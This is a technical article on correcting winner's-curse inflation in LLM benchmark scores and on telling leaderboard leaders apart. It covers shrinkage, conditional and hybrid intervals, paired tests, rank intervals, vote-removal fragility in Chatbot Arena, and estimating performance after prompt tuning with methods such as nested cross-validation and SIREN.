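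The two formulas give different corrections when the upper tail is long. García Rasines's lecture notes *Selective Inference* present an example from Efron in which 5,000 true values are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and measured with a standard error of 1. The slope in the upper tail is close to −1, so Tweedie's formula subtracts about 1 from every high measurement and turns a 7 into a 6. The normal formula, given the same average and spread, would halve the distance to the average and turn the 7 into a 4.

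To estimate the slope, a statistician sorts the scores into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. This works in genetics, where *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes using effect sizes from across the whole genome. But a table of 20 models has only one or two scores in its top bins, so the slope at the winner is mostly extrapolation. An error of 0.3 in that slope would shift the corrected score by 1.1 points. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the method to use other known facts about each case. On a leaderboard these might include a model's size or release date, so a new model's score would shrink toward the scores of similar models instead of toward those of old ones.

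### Whether Bayesian estimates need a correction for selection

Shrinkage is a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible true scores before the test, and updates it with the measured score to get a posterior. The formula doesn't use the number of models or the fact that this one won, so a model that scored 80.2% gets a corrected score of 77.7% whether it beat 19 rivals or took the test alone. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that this is correct, and that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required".

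Senn (2008) illustrated the claim with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. Each run drew ten true values from a known bell curve and added noise with four times their variance to produce the measurements. In 500 runs Senn kept one of the ten at random, and in another 500 the one with the highest measurement. The line predicting true values from measured values had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, against a theoretical 0.20. Winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement predicted about the same true value for a winner as for a random pick. If the prior is known, it already accounts for all the candidates that could have been drawn, so the measurements of the nine actual rivals add no information about the winner's true value.

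In practice nobody knows the prior exactly, so the rivals' scores help estimate the winner's true value. Senn's second model groups similar drugs into classes whose averages are unknown. In one example, the best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the simple prior puts the best drug's true effect at 2. If drugs in a class were identical, Senn's formula would give 1.27 for a class of five and 1.01 for a class of 100. Likewise, the top score among several near-identical variants of an AI model should shrink toward the average for that family.

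*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) traces the apparent immunity to priors that treat the candidates as independent. But even in Senn's grouped model, once the scores are known, it makes no difference whether the drug in question came first. The scores already show which candidate won, so an analysis that uses all of them gains nothing from adding that fact, but problems arise when the losing scores are missing.

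García Rasines distinguishes two kinds of selection, which can be adapted to a developer who publishes only a score above 78%. Suppose the prior is the bell curve around 75% from the running example:

- The developer trains a new model for each attempt and publishes the first one that passes. A published 80.2% still points to a true score of 77.7%, however many attempts failed.
- The developer tests one model on fresh questions again and again, and publishes the first score that passes. Even a poor model will pass eventually, so passing is no evidence of ability, and the right estimate is about 76.1%.

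### When the prior is wrong

The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior. If the prior doesn't match the real spread of models, the corrected score can be too high or too low. A flat prior, which many analysts choose to stay neutral, amounts to assuming an infinite real spread. Real differences then account for 100% of the variance, so the winner's score gets no correction.

Andrews and colleagues tested the normal version on estimates of how well children from different US neighborhoods do as adults. They simulated choosing the best neighborhoods in each of 50 regions. The shrinkage intervals contained the true value in as few as 1% of simulations in some regions and just over 80% in others. The intervals did worse, on average, where the bell curve fit less well. Some forms of shrinkage improve the estimates in a table as a whole even when the prior is wrong, but that doesn't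 make the intervals reliable.

The normal formula does worst on a real breakthrough. If a new model's true score is 88% in a field that averages 75% with a spread of 2 points, a measured 88% shrinks to 81.7%, more than six points too low. Efron and Morris pointed out this weakness and proposed compromises between the shrunken estimate and the raw one. One simple compromise is to cap the correction at one standard error. The new model would then get 86.1%, and an ordinary winner would lose at most 1.94 points instead of 2.5.

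Xu and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tried shrinkage on their 100 artificial leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the scores of all 173 systems.

| Method | Average correction, first place | Remaining bias, first place | Root-mean-square error, first place | Average correction, fifth place |
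|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Shrinkage | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 0.72 |

Shrinkage removed only 22% of the winner's inflation, compared with 85% for the bootstrap. This is probably because weak systems widened the fitted curve, which made nearly all of the winner's lead look real. The fit also ignored the correlation between systems, but that should have made the corrections larger. The result is evidence against shrinking toward the whole field. Shrinking toward a group of serious contenders might do better, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

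### Conditioning on the win

Andrews and colleagues avoid a prior altogether. If two models' noise is independent, the winner's score can be any value above the runner-up's. Given that the model won, its score therefore follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The correction works as follows:

1. For a possible true score, draw the bell curve centered on it and remove the part below the runner-up's score.
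2. Find the true score for which the measured score falls exactly at the median of what remains. This is the corrected score, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.
3. Find the true scores for which the measured score would fall at the top and bottom 2.5% points. These are the ends of a 95% interval.

The table applies this and three other intervals to a model that scored 80%, with a standard error of 1.94 points and one rival.

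| Method | Rival scored 74% | Rival scored 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.0 (76.2 to 83.8) | 80.0 (76.2 to 83.8) |
| Conditional | 80.0 (76.1 to 83.8) | 75.2 (52.2 to 83.1) |
| Hybrid | 80.0 (76.0 to 83.8) | 75.6 (74.2 to 83.2) |
| Zoom correction | interval only (75.7 to 84.3) | interval only (75.7 to 84.3) |

The correction disappears when the lead is six points, because the cutoff removes almost nothing. When the lead is half a point, the conditional estimate falls below the rival's score and the interval widens to 31 points.

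The interval is so wide because conditioning on the win discards the evidence that the win provides. A model with a true score of 60% would almost never reach the cutoff of 79.5% on this test. If it did, it would usually land just above the cutoff, but about 7% of the time it would score 80% or more. So, given the win, a score of 80% is compatible with a true score of 60%. Zrnic and Fithian, whose method appears below, cite a proof that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

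*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates the problem as a test. An evaluator can conclude that the winner's true score exceeds some standard only if the winner's p-value is smaller than the error rate times the runner-up's p-value. A strong runner-up therefore makes it harder to show that the winner exceeds the standard. Suppose the standard is 75%, the error rate is 5%, and the winner's p-value is 0.005. If the runner-up scores 74%, with a p-value of 0.70, the threshold is 0.035 and the winner passes. If the runner-up scores 79.5%, with a p-value of 0.010, the threshold falls to 0.0005 and the winner fails.

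When models answer the same questions, their scores are correlated, which makes the correction smaller. For two models with equal standard errors and correlation ρ, the cutoff moves down to the winner's score minus lead / (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.6, a lead of half a point counts as 1.25 points, the corrected score rises from 75.2% to 78.6%, and the interval narrows to 68.6% to 83.6%. Anyone who ignores this correlation when applying the method to a benchmark will correct too much.

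### The hybrid method

The conditional method produces intervals that contain the winning model's true score 95% of the time among the contests that any particular model wins. This guarantee is stricter than most leaderboard readers need, since they only need the intervals to be right 95% of the time overall, whichever model wins. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method as the default.

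The hybrid starts with simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all the models' true scores fall within them in 99.5% of contests. In the two-model example, the winner's interval runs from 74.1% to 85.9%. The hybrid then conditions on the model having won and on its true score lying in this range, and adjusts the error rate for the 0.5% of contests in which the range is wrong. The resulting interval cannot extend beyond the range, so its low end in the near tie rises from 52.2% to 74.2%. The corrected score hardly changes, however, and is still more than four points below the measured one.

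Interval widths differed similarly in the neighborhood data, averaging 1.13 percentile points without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid correction and 21.46 with the conditional correction. The estimated advantage of the chosen neighborhoods fell from 12.25 points to 10.27 with the hybrid correction and 8.19 with the conditional correction.

These methods can also show that luck does not explain a disappointing retest. A job-training program at one of 13 US sites appeared to raise participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a replication at 12 new sites found a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the 13 sites, the winner's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high. Yet the actual winner was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Even allowing for imprecise standard errors, Andrews and colleagues concluded that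 the program had probably worked differently at the new sites. Similarly, if a benchmark leader is several standard errors ahead and then drops sharply on new questions, the model probably performs differently on those questions, and luck in the first test is not the explanation.

### A newer interval that adapts to the competition

The hybrid still assumes bell-curve noise with known correlations. In simulations from *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), its intervals also varied considerably in width and widened as the number of candidates rose. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers the zoom correction as an alternative, which needs only a limit on how often each score is off by a given amount.

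A simultaneous interval for 20 models divides its 5% chance of error among all of them, including those with no realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction tests each possible set of true scores, and the test allows each model's measured score to be off by at least half the gap between its true score and the best one. A model far behind almost never has an error that large, so nearly all of the 5% is left for the models near the top. The winner's interval is the range of its true scores across the sets that pass the test.

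With independent noise of 1.94 points, the interval for the best of 20 tied models is about ±5.8 points. If all but three models are far behind, it approaches ±4.6, and if all but one are, it approaches the ordinary ±3.8. But the interval adapts slowly, and a six-point lead in the two-model table is still too small to narrow it. It also gives no corrected score, so a developer who must publish one number needs another method.

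### What each method needs and returns

For the winner at 80.2% in the table of 20 models, shrinkage gives 77.7% whatever the runner-up scored. Conditioning on the win, with independent noise, gives 78.2% if the runner-up scored 79.2% and 80.0% if it scored 77.2%. Shrinkage is the better choice when the models are similar enough for their average to be informative, but it is a poor choice when the leader belongs to a new generation. The bootstrap did best in the SWE-bench simulations, so anyone with question-level results has good reason to prefer it. If only total scores are available, one can shrink toward the leading group and add a hybrid or zoom interval.

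| Method | Needs | Assumes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shrinkage | All scores, standard errors, a rough correlation | True scores and noise follow bell curves | A corrected score and interval for every model, right on average over the group |
| Tweedie's formula | Hundreds of scores or more, standard errors | Bell-curve noise, a smooth distribution of scores | A corrected score for every model |
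| Conditional | Scores, standard errors, correlations | Bell-curve noise | A corrected score and an interval valid for each possible winner, often very wide |
| Hybrid | The same as conditional | The same as conditional | A corrected score and a shorter interval, valid on average over winners |
| Zoom correction | Scores and limits on their errors; correlations help | The limits on the errors are right | An interval only |
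| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Every model's result on every question | Independent questions, a suitable resample size | A corrected score for each place in the table |

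## Deciding whether the leader is really the best model

Even after a winner's score is lowered to allow for luck, another model may be better. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and the third-placed system solved 394. The bootstrap correction leaves the leaders only 0.1 points ahead of that system, so a buyer still needs to know whether solving two more tasks reflects a real difference in ability.

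### Comparing two models question by question

Leaderboards often print a confidence interval beside each score. Here the 95% intervals would be 79.2 ± 3.6 and 78.8 ± 3.6 points, which overlap almost completely. But overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ, because each interval allows for luck that affects both models equally and so doesn't change the gap between them.

A paired comparison removes the shared luck by using only the questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose there are 60 of these. The leader alone is right on b = 31 of them, and its rival alone is right on c = 29. With n questions in total:

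standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is 1.55 points. The lead of 0.4 points is about a quarter of that, and a 95% interval for the true difference runs from −2.6 to +3.4 points. McNemar's test also gives little evidence that the leader is better. It treats each of the 60 questions that only one model got right as a coin toss. The leader got 31 of them right and the other model got 29, and a fair coin tossed 60 times splits at least that unevenly about 90% of the time. If the two models seemed equally promising before the test, the chance that the leader is truly better is about 60%.

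Pairing can also reveal a difference that separate intervals hide. For example, another model with 378 correct answers is 3.6 points behind the leader. Their intervals overlap, with 71.8% to 79.4% for this model and 75.6% to 82.8% for the leader. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and the lead could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 60 questions and the leader is right on 39 of them, the standard error is about 1.5 points. If each model were equally likely to be right on those 60 questions, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

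Shorter intervals would not fix the problem, because the standard error of the difference between two models depends on how many questions they disagree on. It is 0.6 points for two near-copies that disagree on 10 of the 500 questions, and 2.0 points for two dissimilar models that disagree on 100. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* concludes that one error bar per model can't, in general, be right for every comparison. The paper also compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Resampling the SWE-bench Verified tasks separately for each run showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the tasks put one run 1.7 standard errors ahead, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

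The paired standard error also determines how long a test must be to detect a given gap. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula, which for close scores is approximately:

questions needed = 2.80² × share of questions in dispute / gap²

The 2.80 combines a 5% risk of a false alarm with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With 12% of questions in dispute, as in the example, detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take about 59,000 questions. A 500-question test can reliably detect only gaps of 4.3 points or more.

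Even long benchmarks can fall short of this standard. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it was too short to meet it for four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in its top ten. The number rose to six after accounting for correlation between questions on the same subject. Failing the standard doesn't show that two models are equal, and a gap can fail it and still be statistically significant.

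Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on an older leaderboard. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the result that common sample-size calculators give for one model by (1 − correlation), because this gives only about half the number needed. For example, a test needs 1,028 questions to tell a model at 65% from one at 60% when the correlation is 0.3, but the shortcut gives 515.

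### Finding every model that could be the best

A paired test is designed for two models that someone named in advance. A leader is the top scorer among many, and a test against one rival at a time ignores that selection. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method that the statistician Hsu, in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, set out in 1984, allows for it. The method returns every model that could plausibly have the highest true score. With question-level results, it can work as follows:

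1. Pick one model as the candidate. For each rival, calculate the rival's lead over the candidate and the paired standard error of that lead. A rival that scored lower has a negative lead.
2. Resample the questions several thousand times, keeping all models' results on a question together. In each resample, measure how far each lead rises above its value on the full test, in standard errors, and record the largest rise.
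3. Set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of these largest rises exceed.
4. Rule the candidate out if any rival's lead on the full test is greater than the cutoff.
5. Repeat with every other model as the candidate. The models that remain form the set.

The set leaves out the truly best model only if a rival leads it by more than the cutoff. No rival has a higher true score, so only noise can produce such a lead, and it does so at most about 5% of the time. The set therefore contains the best model at least about 95% of the time, however many weaker models are in the table.

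Suppose 20 models take the 500-question test and the standard error is 1.55 points for every pair. If the noise follows a bell curve, the cutoff is 2.63 standard errors, or 4.1 points. The model with 378 correct answers stays in the set, even though a test against the leader alone seemed to rule it out.

Hsu's intervals give more detail by estimating the difference between each model's true score and the best true score among the others. The table is based on the assumption that the models not shown scored below 394.

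| Correct answers | Measured gap to the best other model | 95% interval for the true gap | Could be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | +0.4 | −3.7 to +4.5 | Yes |
| 394 | −0.4 | −4.5 to +3.7 | Yes |
| 378 | −3.6 | −7.7 to +0.5 | Yes |
| 370 | −5.2 | −9.3 to 0 | No |

A model whose interval ends at zero is ruled out as the best, and one whose interval starts at zero is identified as the best. According to the software company Minitab, the method makes fewer comparisons than a test of all pairs, so its intervals are narrower. The versions in statistics packages are usually for separate samples, such as products from different factories, but models that answer the same questions need the paired version.

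The method also assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of that model's performance. If a developer entered only the highest-scoring of several private variants, that variant's inflated score could cause the method to exclude a better model from the set.

### How often the named winner is the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery* applied a paired bootstrap version of the method to data modeled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When the researchers resampled the questions, the top scorer was the truly best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same instability.

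These percentages measure how often the wrong model wins, not how much worse it is than the best one. When dozens of models are nearly equal, the best seldom comes first, but the winner may be almost as good. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 questions. The worse one won 43% of the time, so a buyer who always took the winner would lose only about 0.2 percentage points on average. The size of the set is more informative, because it shows how many alternatives a buyer can still consider.

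The set can also be small. Zrnic and Fithian used their zoom correction to build a similar set from Chatbot Arena votes, and it contained only one model, a version of GPT-4o.

### Rank probabilities, rank intervals and tiers

Xu and colleagues estimate the full range of positions each model could hold, not only which models could be first. They reuse the resamples from their score correction and count how often each model takes each position. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%.

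A figure of 30% is roughly a forecast of how often the system would come first on a new test, not the probability that it is truly the best. Each resample has only 268 tasks, so its scores are 1.37 times as noisy as those from the full test. The difference between two independent full tests would be about 1.41 times as noisy as one test, so the resamples vary about as much as a real repeat would.

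To get an 80% rank interval, Xu and colleagues cut off the most extreme 10% of a model's positions at each end. The intervals run from 1st to 6th for both leaders and from 1st to 7th for the third-placed system. They then group the models into tiers:

1. Start the first tier with the top model and its rank interval.
2. Add the next model if its interval shares at least one position with all the intervals already in the tier.
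3. Otherwise, close the tier and start a new one with that model.

This puts 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier. Requiring more certainty widens the intervals and enlarges the tier to 15 systems at the 90% level, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks in the study had more than one model in the top tier at the 80% level. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following questions, 19 of the 81 models were in the top tier.

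A model can be in the top tier without plausibly being the best. The rank intervals of all 13 systems in the tier include sixth place, but not all of them include first. The fourth-placed system's interval, for example, runs from 2nd to 13th. Multiple comparisons with the best is a more direct way to find out which systems might be the best.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses paired tests to build an interval for each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The tests can be set so that, 95% of the time, the interval for a single model contains its true rank, or so that all the intervals contain the true ranks at once, which makes them wider. A reader who scans a whole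 table for its leader needs the wider intervals.

Neuhof and Benjamini's results on MMLU show how much the intervals depend on what counts as a repeat of the test. The data covered 15 models and 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating every answer as a separate observation clearly distinguished the models, but that result applies only to these questions and prompts. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The wider intervals are more appropriate for a buyer whose work involves subjects outside the benchmark.

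A leaderboard can rank most models reliably even when the order at the top is uncertain. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how much of a benchmark's final order can be established from only some of its questions. Half of MMLU's questions settled the order of 86% of the pairs among 395 models. Among the top twenty models, three-quarters of the questions settled only 63% of the pairs.

### Two votes out of 57,477

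Models on vote-based leaderboards don't all answer the same questions, so their results can't be paired question by question. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, instead looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores and removes the votes that help the leader most. It then refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed.

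In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, preferred GPT-4's answer both times.

The researchers chose the two votes for their effect, so this result doesn't measure sampling error, which comes from random variation. When they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. We can use that to roughly estimate the lead. Removing a random 1% typically shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that stays first 77% of the time is ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors. The two models were practically tied, and an ordinary standard error for their difference would have shown it.

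The tiny percentage of votes is also less alarming than it sounds, because even a statistically solid lead can depend on a very small share of the votes. In a contest between two models with n votes, a lead of two standard errors is 2√n more wins than losses, and removing that many of the leader's wins erases it. That is about 480 votes out of 57,477, or 0.8%, and only 0.2% of a million votes.

MT-bench was much more stable than Chatbot Arena. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its design, with 80 carefully written questions and expert voters, may explain the difference. But MT-bench also has fewer votes, which alone would raise the percentage about fourfold if the leads were the same number of standard errors. The gap between the top two models matters more. When the researchers removed every battle involving Chatbot Arena's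 second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two.

Arena's interval-based ranks place one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. When the analysis was repeated with these ranks, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. This doesn't show that the intervals are wrong, since any rule with a sharp boundary will have some models close to it.

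Unlike the usual confidence interval, the vote-removal test doesn't assume that votes are independent, an assumption that is doubtful if the same people vote many times. The test also identifies the votes a result depends on, so that someone can inspect them. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the people who cast those votes may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". But the test is poorly suited to finding a bias that most voters share, such as a preference for longer answers, because removing a few votes would hardly change it.

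### Choosing within a tied group

A buyer can choose among the remaining models by price, speed or license terms. These are unrelated to luck on the benchmark, so choosing by them doesn't inflate the chosen model's score any further. The score may still be a little too high, because the model had to score well to enter the group.

But the models in the group are not necessarily equally good, because a short test can't rule out weak ones. The lower end of Hsu's interval shows how much a buyer could lose. In the earlier table, the model with 394 correct answers could be up to 4.5 points worse than the best, and the one with 378 up to 7.7 points worse. Someone willing to give up 5 points for a lower price could accept the first but not the second. Neuhof and Benjamini similarly recommend deciding in advance what difference is too small to matter, and use 2 points as an example.

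The Decoder recommends trying models on one's own daily work. Such a test measures what the buyer cares about, but picking the top scorer brings back the winner's curse. Suppose five models, each with a true score of 79%, take a test of 100 of the buyer's tasks, and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.5. The formula for equally good models gives an inflation of 3.3 points, so the winner will score about 82% on average.

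A test of that size will rarely separate models that a larger benchmark could not. The standard error of the difference between two of these models is about 4 points, and reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take about 520 tasks. A sensible rule is to choose the cheapest model before the test and switch only if another beats it by a margin fixed in advance, such as 8 points. If another model does win by that margin, its measured lead will probably be larger than its true lead, so the buyer should run both models on new tasks before relying on it.

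## Reporting a system tuned on the benchmark

Before a system reaches a leaderboard, its developers have usually tried different prompts, settings, random seeds and agent programs on benchmark questions and kept the version that scored highest. They then report that version's score. Automatic tuners do this on a larger scale, writing and testing prompts without human help.

### Two quantities behind one reported score

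Suppose a team writes 20 prompts for one model and tests them on 500 questions. As in the earlier example with 20 models, the prompts average 75%, their true scores have a spread of 2 points, and the noise has a correlation of 0.6. The winner will score about 79.4%, and readers might take that number as an estimate of either of two things:

- The true score of the winning prompt. A customer who will use exactly this prompt needs to know it.
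- The average true score of the winners if the team repeated the whole search many times, with new prompts and new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* calls this procedure-level performance. It is the score to expect on fresh data from tuning with a given budget and then deploying the result. Anyone who wants to compare two tuning methods, or who plans to repeat the search later, needs this number.

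In the example, procedure-level performance is about 78.2%. Any one winner's true score typically differs from that by about 1.4 points, because some searches find a better prompt than others. The reported maximum overestimates both quantities by 1.2 points on average because of luck.

Procedure-level performance also depends on the budget. With 50 prompts instead of 20, it rises to about 78.8%, while the reported score rises to 80.3%. The longer search finds better prompts, but it also inflates the reported score more.

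### Nested cross-validation

Researchers who work with small datasets encountered this problem long before language models. They often use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, trains a model on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Many also use it for tuning, choosing the setting with the best cross-validated score and then reporting that same score.

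*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured the resulting inflation on artificial data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 gene measurements per sample. None of the genes differed between the classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new samples. After tuning, the average cross-validated accuracy was 62.2% for one type of classifier and 58.3% for another.

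Their remedy was nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside every round of testing:

1. Set one of the 40 samples aside.
2. Run the complete tuning procedure on the other 39, including its own cross-validation, and train a classifier with the winning setting.
3. Test this classifier on the sample set aside.
4. Repeat for all 40 samples and average the results.

Tuning doesn't use the sample that tests its result, so luck in the choice of setting can't raise the score. Different rounds may choose different settings, so the average score describes the procedure rather than a single finished classifier. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, a review of gene-expression methods, makes the same distinction for cross-validation in general.

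Nested cross-validation gave an average accuracy of 45.8% on the data without a signal, where the true accuracy was 50.0%. When ten of the genes differed between the classes, it gave 64.7%, compared with a true accuracy of 68.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both shortfalls to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the first shortfall, because more training data doesn't improve accuracy when there is no signal. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier toward the wrong class.

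*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that Stone had already defined this method, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be.

Tuning too hard can also make the system itself worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 small datasets and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. On average, that error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. They also found that the effects of this overfitting were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They concluded that researchers should compare combinations of an algorithm and a tuning procedure, and redo the tuning for every new sample of data. *Model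 validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise treats fitting, selection and scoring as a single process to be validated.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that the highest measured average tends to overstate the best candidate's true score, whereas cross-validation tends to understate it because it sometimes picks the wrong candidate. The accuracy of different versions of cross-validation varied so much between settings that no general rule was always best.

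The main obstacle to using nested cross-validation with language models is the compute it requires. With five outer parts, it needs five complete searches, and one search may use millions of tokens.

### Expected best score by number of trials

A cheaper proposal is to report how the best score depends on the number of attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, calculate this from the scores that a team has already collected. If a random search produced N scores, sorted from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_N), the expected best of n trials is:

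expected best of n = sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the chance that the highest of n random draws from the recorded scores is the ith score. Calculating the sum for every n up to N gives a curve of the best score a team with a smaller budget could have expected.

Such curves can show that the ranking of two models depends on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tuned two classifiers on a sentiment task with 50 random trials each. The best neural network scored 40.5% and the best logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 39.8%. But logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about ten trials. For BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text, the expected best score reached the published one only after about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics chip. The original paper did not report a tuning budget.

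The curve describes scores on the same questions used to choose the winner, so luck inflates it. If all 20 prompts in the earlier example were equally good, an accurate curve would still rise from 75.0% for one prompt to 77.3% for 20. A team with a second set of questions can correct this by keeping the weights in the formula and replacing each vᵢ with the same candidate's score on the second set. The curve then estimates how much a larger search improves real performance.

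Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula draws the n trials with replacement, so it can count the same trial twice, which makes the expected best score too low. The error is largest when n equals N. When both are 50, the formula gives the highest score a weight of only 64%, but the weight should be 100% because the best of all 50 trials is always that score. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased version that averages over all sets of n different trials.

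In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the bias put the weaker of two models ahead for n from 20 to 25. They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals for the expected best score, based on 50 trials. At n = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

The unbiased version can be less accurate than the original. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators in 10,000 simulations, and the original had the lowest mean squared error because it varied less than the unbiased one. The choice matters little when n is far below N. For the best of five trials out of 50, the original gives the top score a weight of 9.6%, and the unbiased version gives it 10%.

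Both versions assume that the trials are independent. Many prompt tuners violate this assumption because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the curve doesn't show what a shorter search would have found.

### How SIREN works

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN that needs only one completed search. It works as follows:

1. Run the tuner on its own questions, then freeze a shortlist of the candidates it found. The main experiments kept ten from a random search and six from DSPy, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically.
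2. Take a separate pool of questions that the tuner never used and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, so that better candidates get more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and calculate the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

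The estimate is the expected score of a rule that picks one candidate from the shortlist at random, using the weights as probabilities. As in sample splitting, the questions used to set the weights in each split don't count toward that split's score.

For the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each question contributed to the estimate, both by changing the weights in some splits and by changing the held-out scores in others. It subtracts the average contribution from each question's contribution, multiplies the result by a random number from a bell curve centered on zero, and adds up the products. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of questions. In each repetition, every system gets the same random number for a given question, so comparisons between systems account for the luck they share from being tested on the same questions.

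None of this requires rerunning the tuner. In one test, the random reweighting took 7.5 milliseconds, while resampling the questions and recalculating every split took 281.

### Results when the true scores are known

In simulations with pools of 100 to 2,000 questions and two to ten candidates, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the value they were meant to estimate between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time.

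Ordinary intervals, centered on the winner's inflated score, did much worse than SIREN's when there were many candidates. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's.

In the earlier experiment with two equally good systems, unequal search effort also affected which one scored higher. With three candidates each, system A had the higher reported maximum 48.3% of the time. This rose to 94.0% when A had 50 candidates and the other still had three. SIREN's average error for A was at most 0.3 points. Its intervals for the two systems overlapped in every trial, so neither system ever won, but requiring separate intervals is a much stricter standard than comparing two scores.

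### Tuned prompts against the default on MMLU-Pro

The researchers then tuned 11 open-weight models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two tuners and four budgets. For each of the 176 combinations, they asked whether the tuned system beat the default prompt. Reporting the highest score on the evaluation pool gave the same answer as their reference value in 109 combinations, and SIREN did so in 167.

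Much of the disagreement in those figures comes from how the reference value is calculated, so they are weaker evidence of a winner's curse than they appear. The reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which barely favors the better candidates. At the setting used in these experiments, a candidate that scores 80% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 70%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and a team that deploys only the winner should expect to do better than that.

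The table shows three cases from the math questions with random search. The fourth column comes from choosing a single winner on part of the pool and scoring it on the rest, averaged over repeated splits.

| Model and tuning budget | Default prompt | Highest score on the whole pool | Winner on held-out questions | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.5 million tokens | 32.9% | 37.3% | 35.9% | 34.3% |
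| GLM-4, 1.5 million tokens | 23.2% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| Phi-3.5, 500,000 tokens | 19.2% | 23.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

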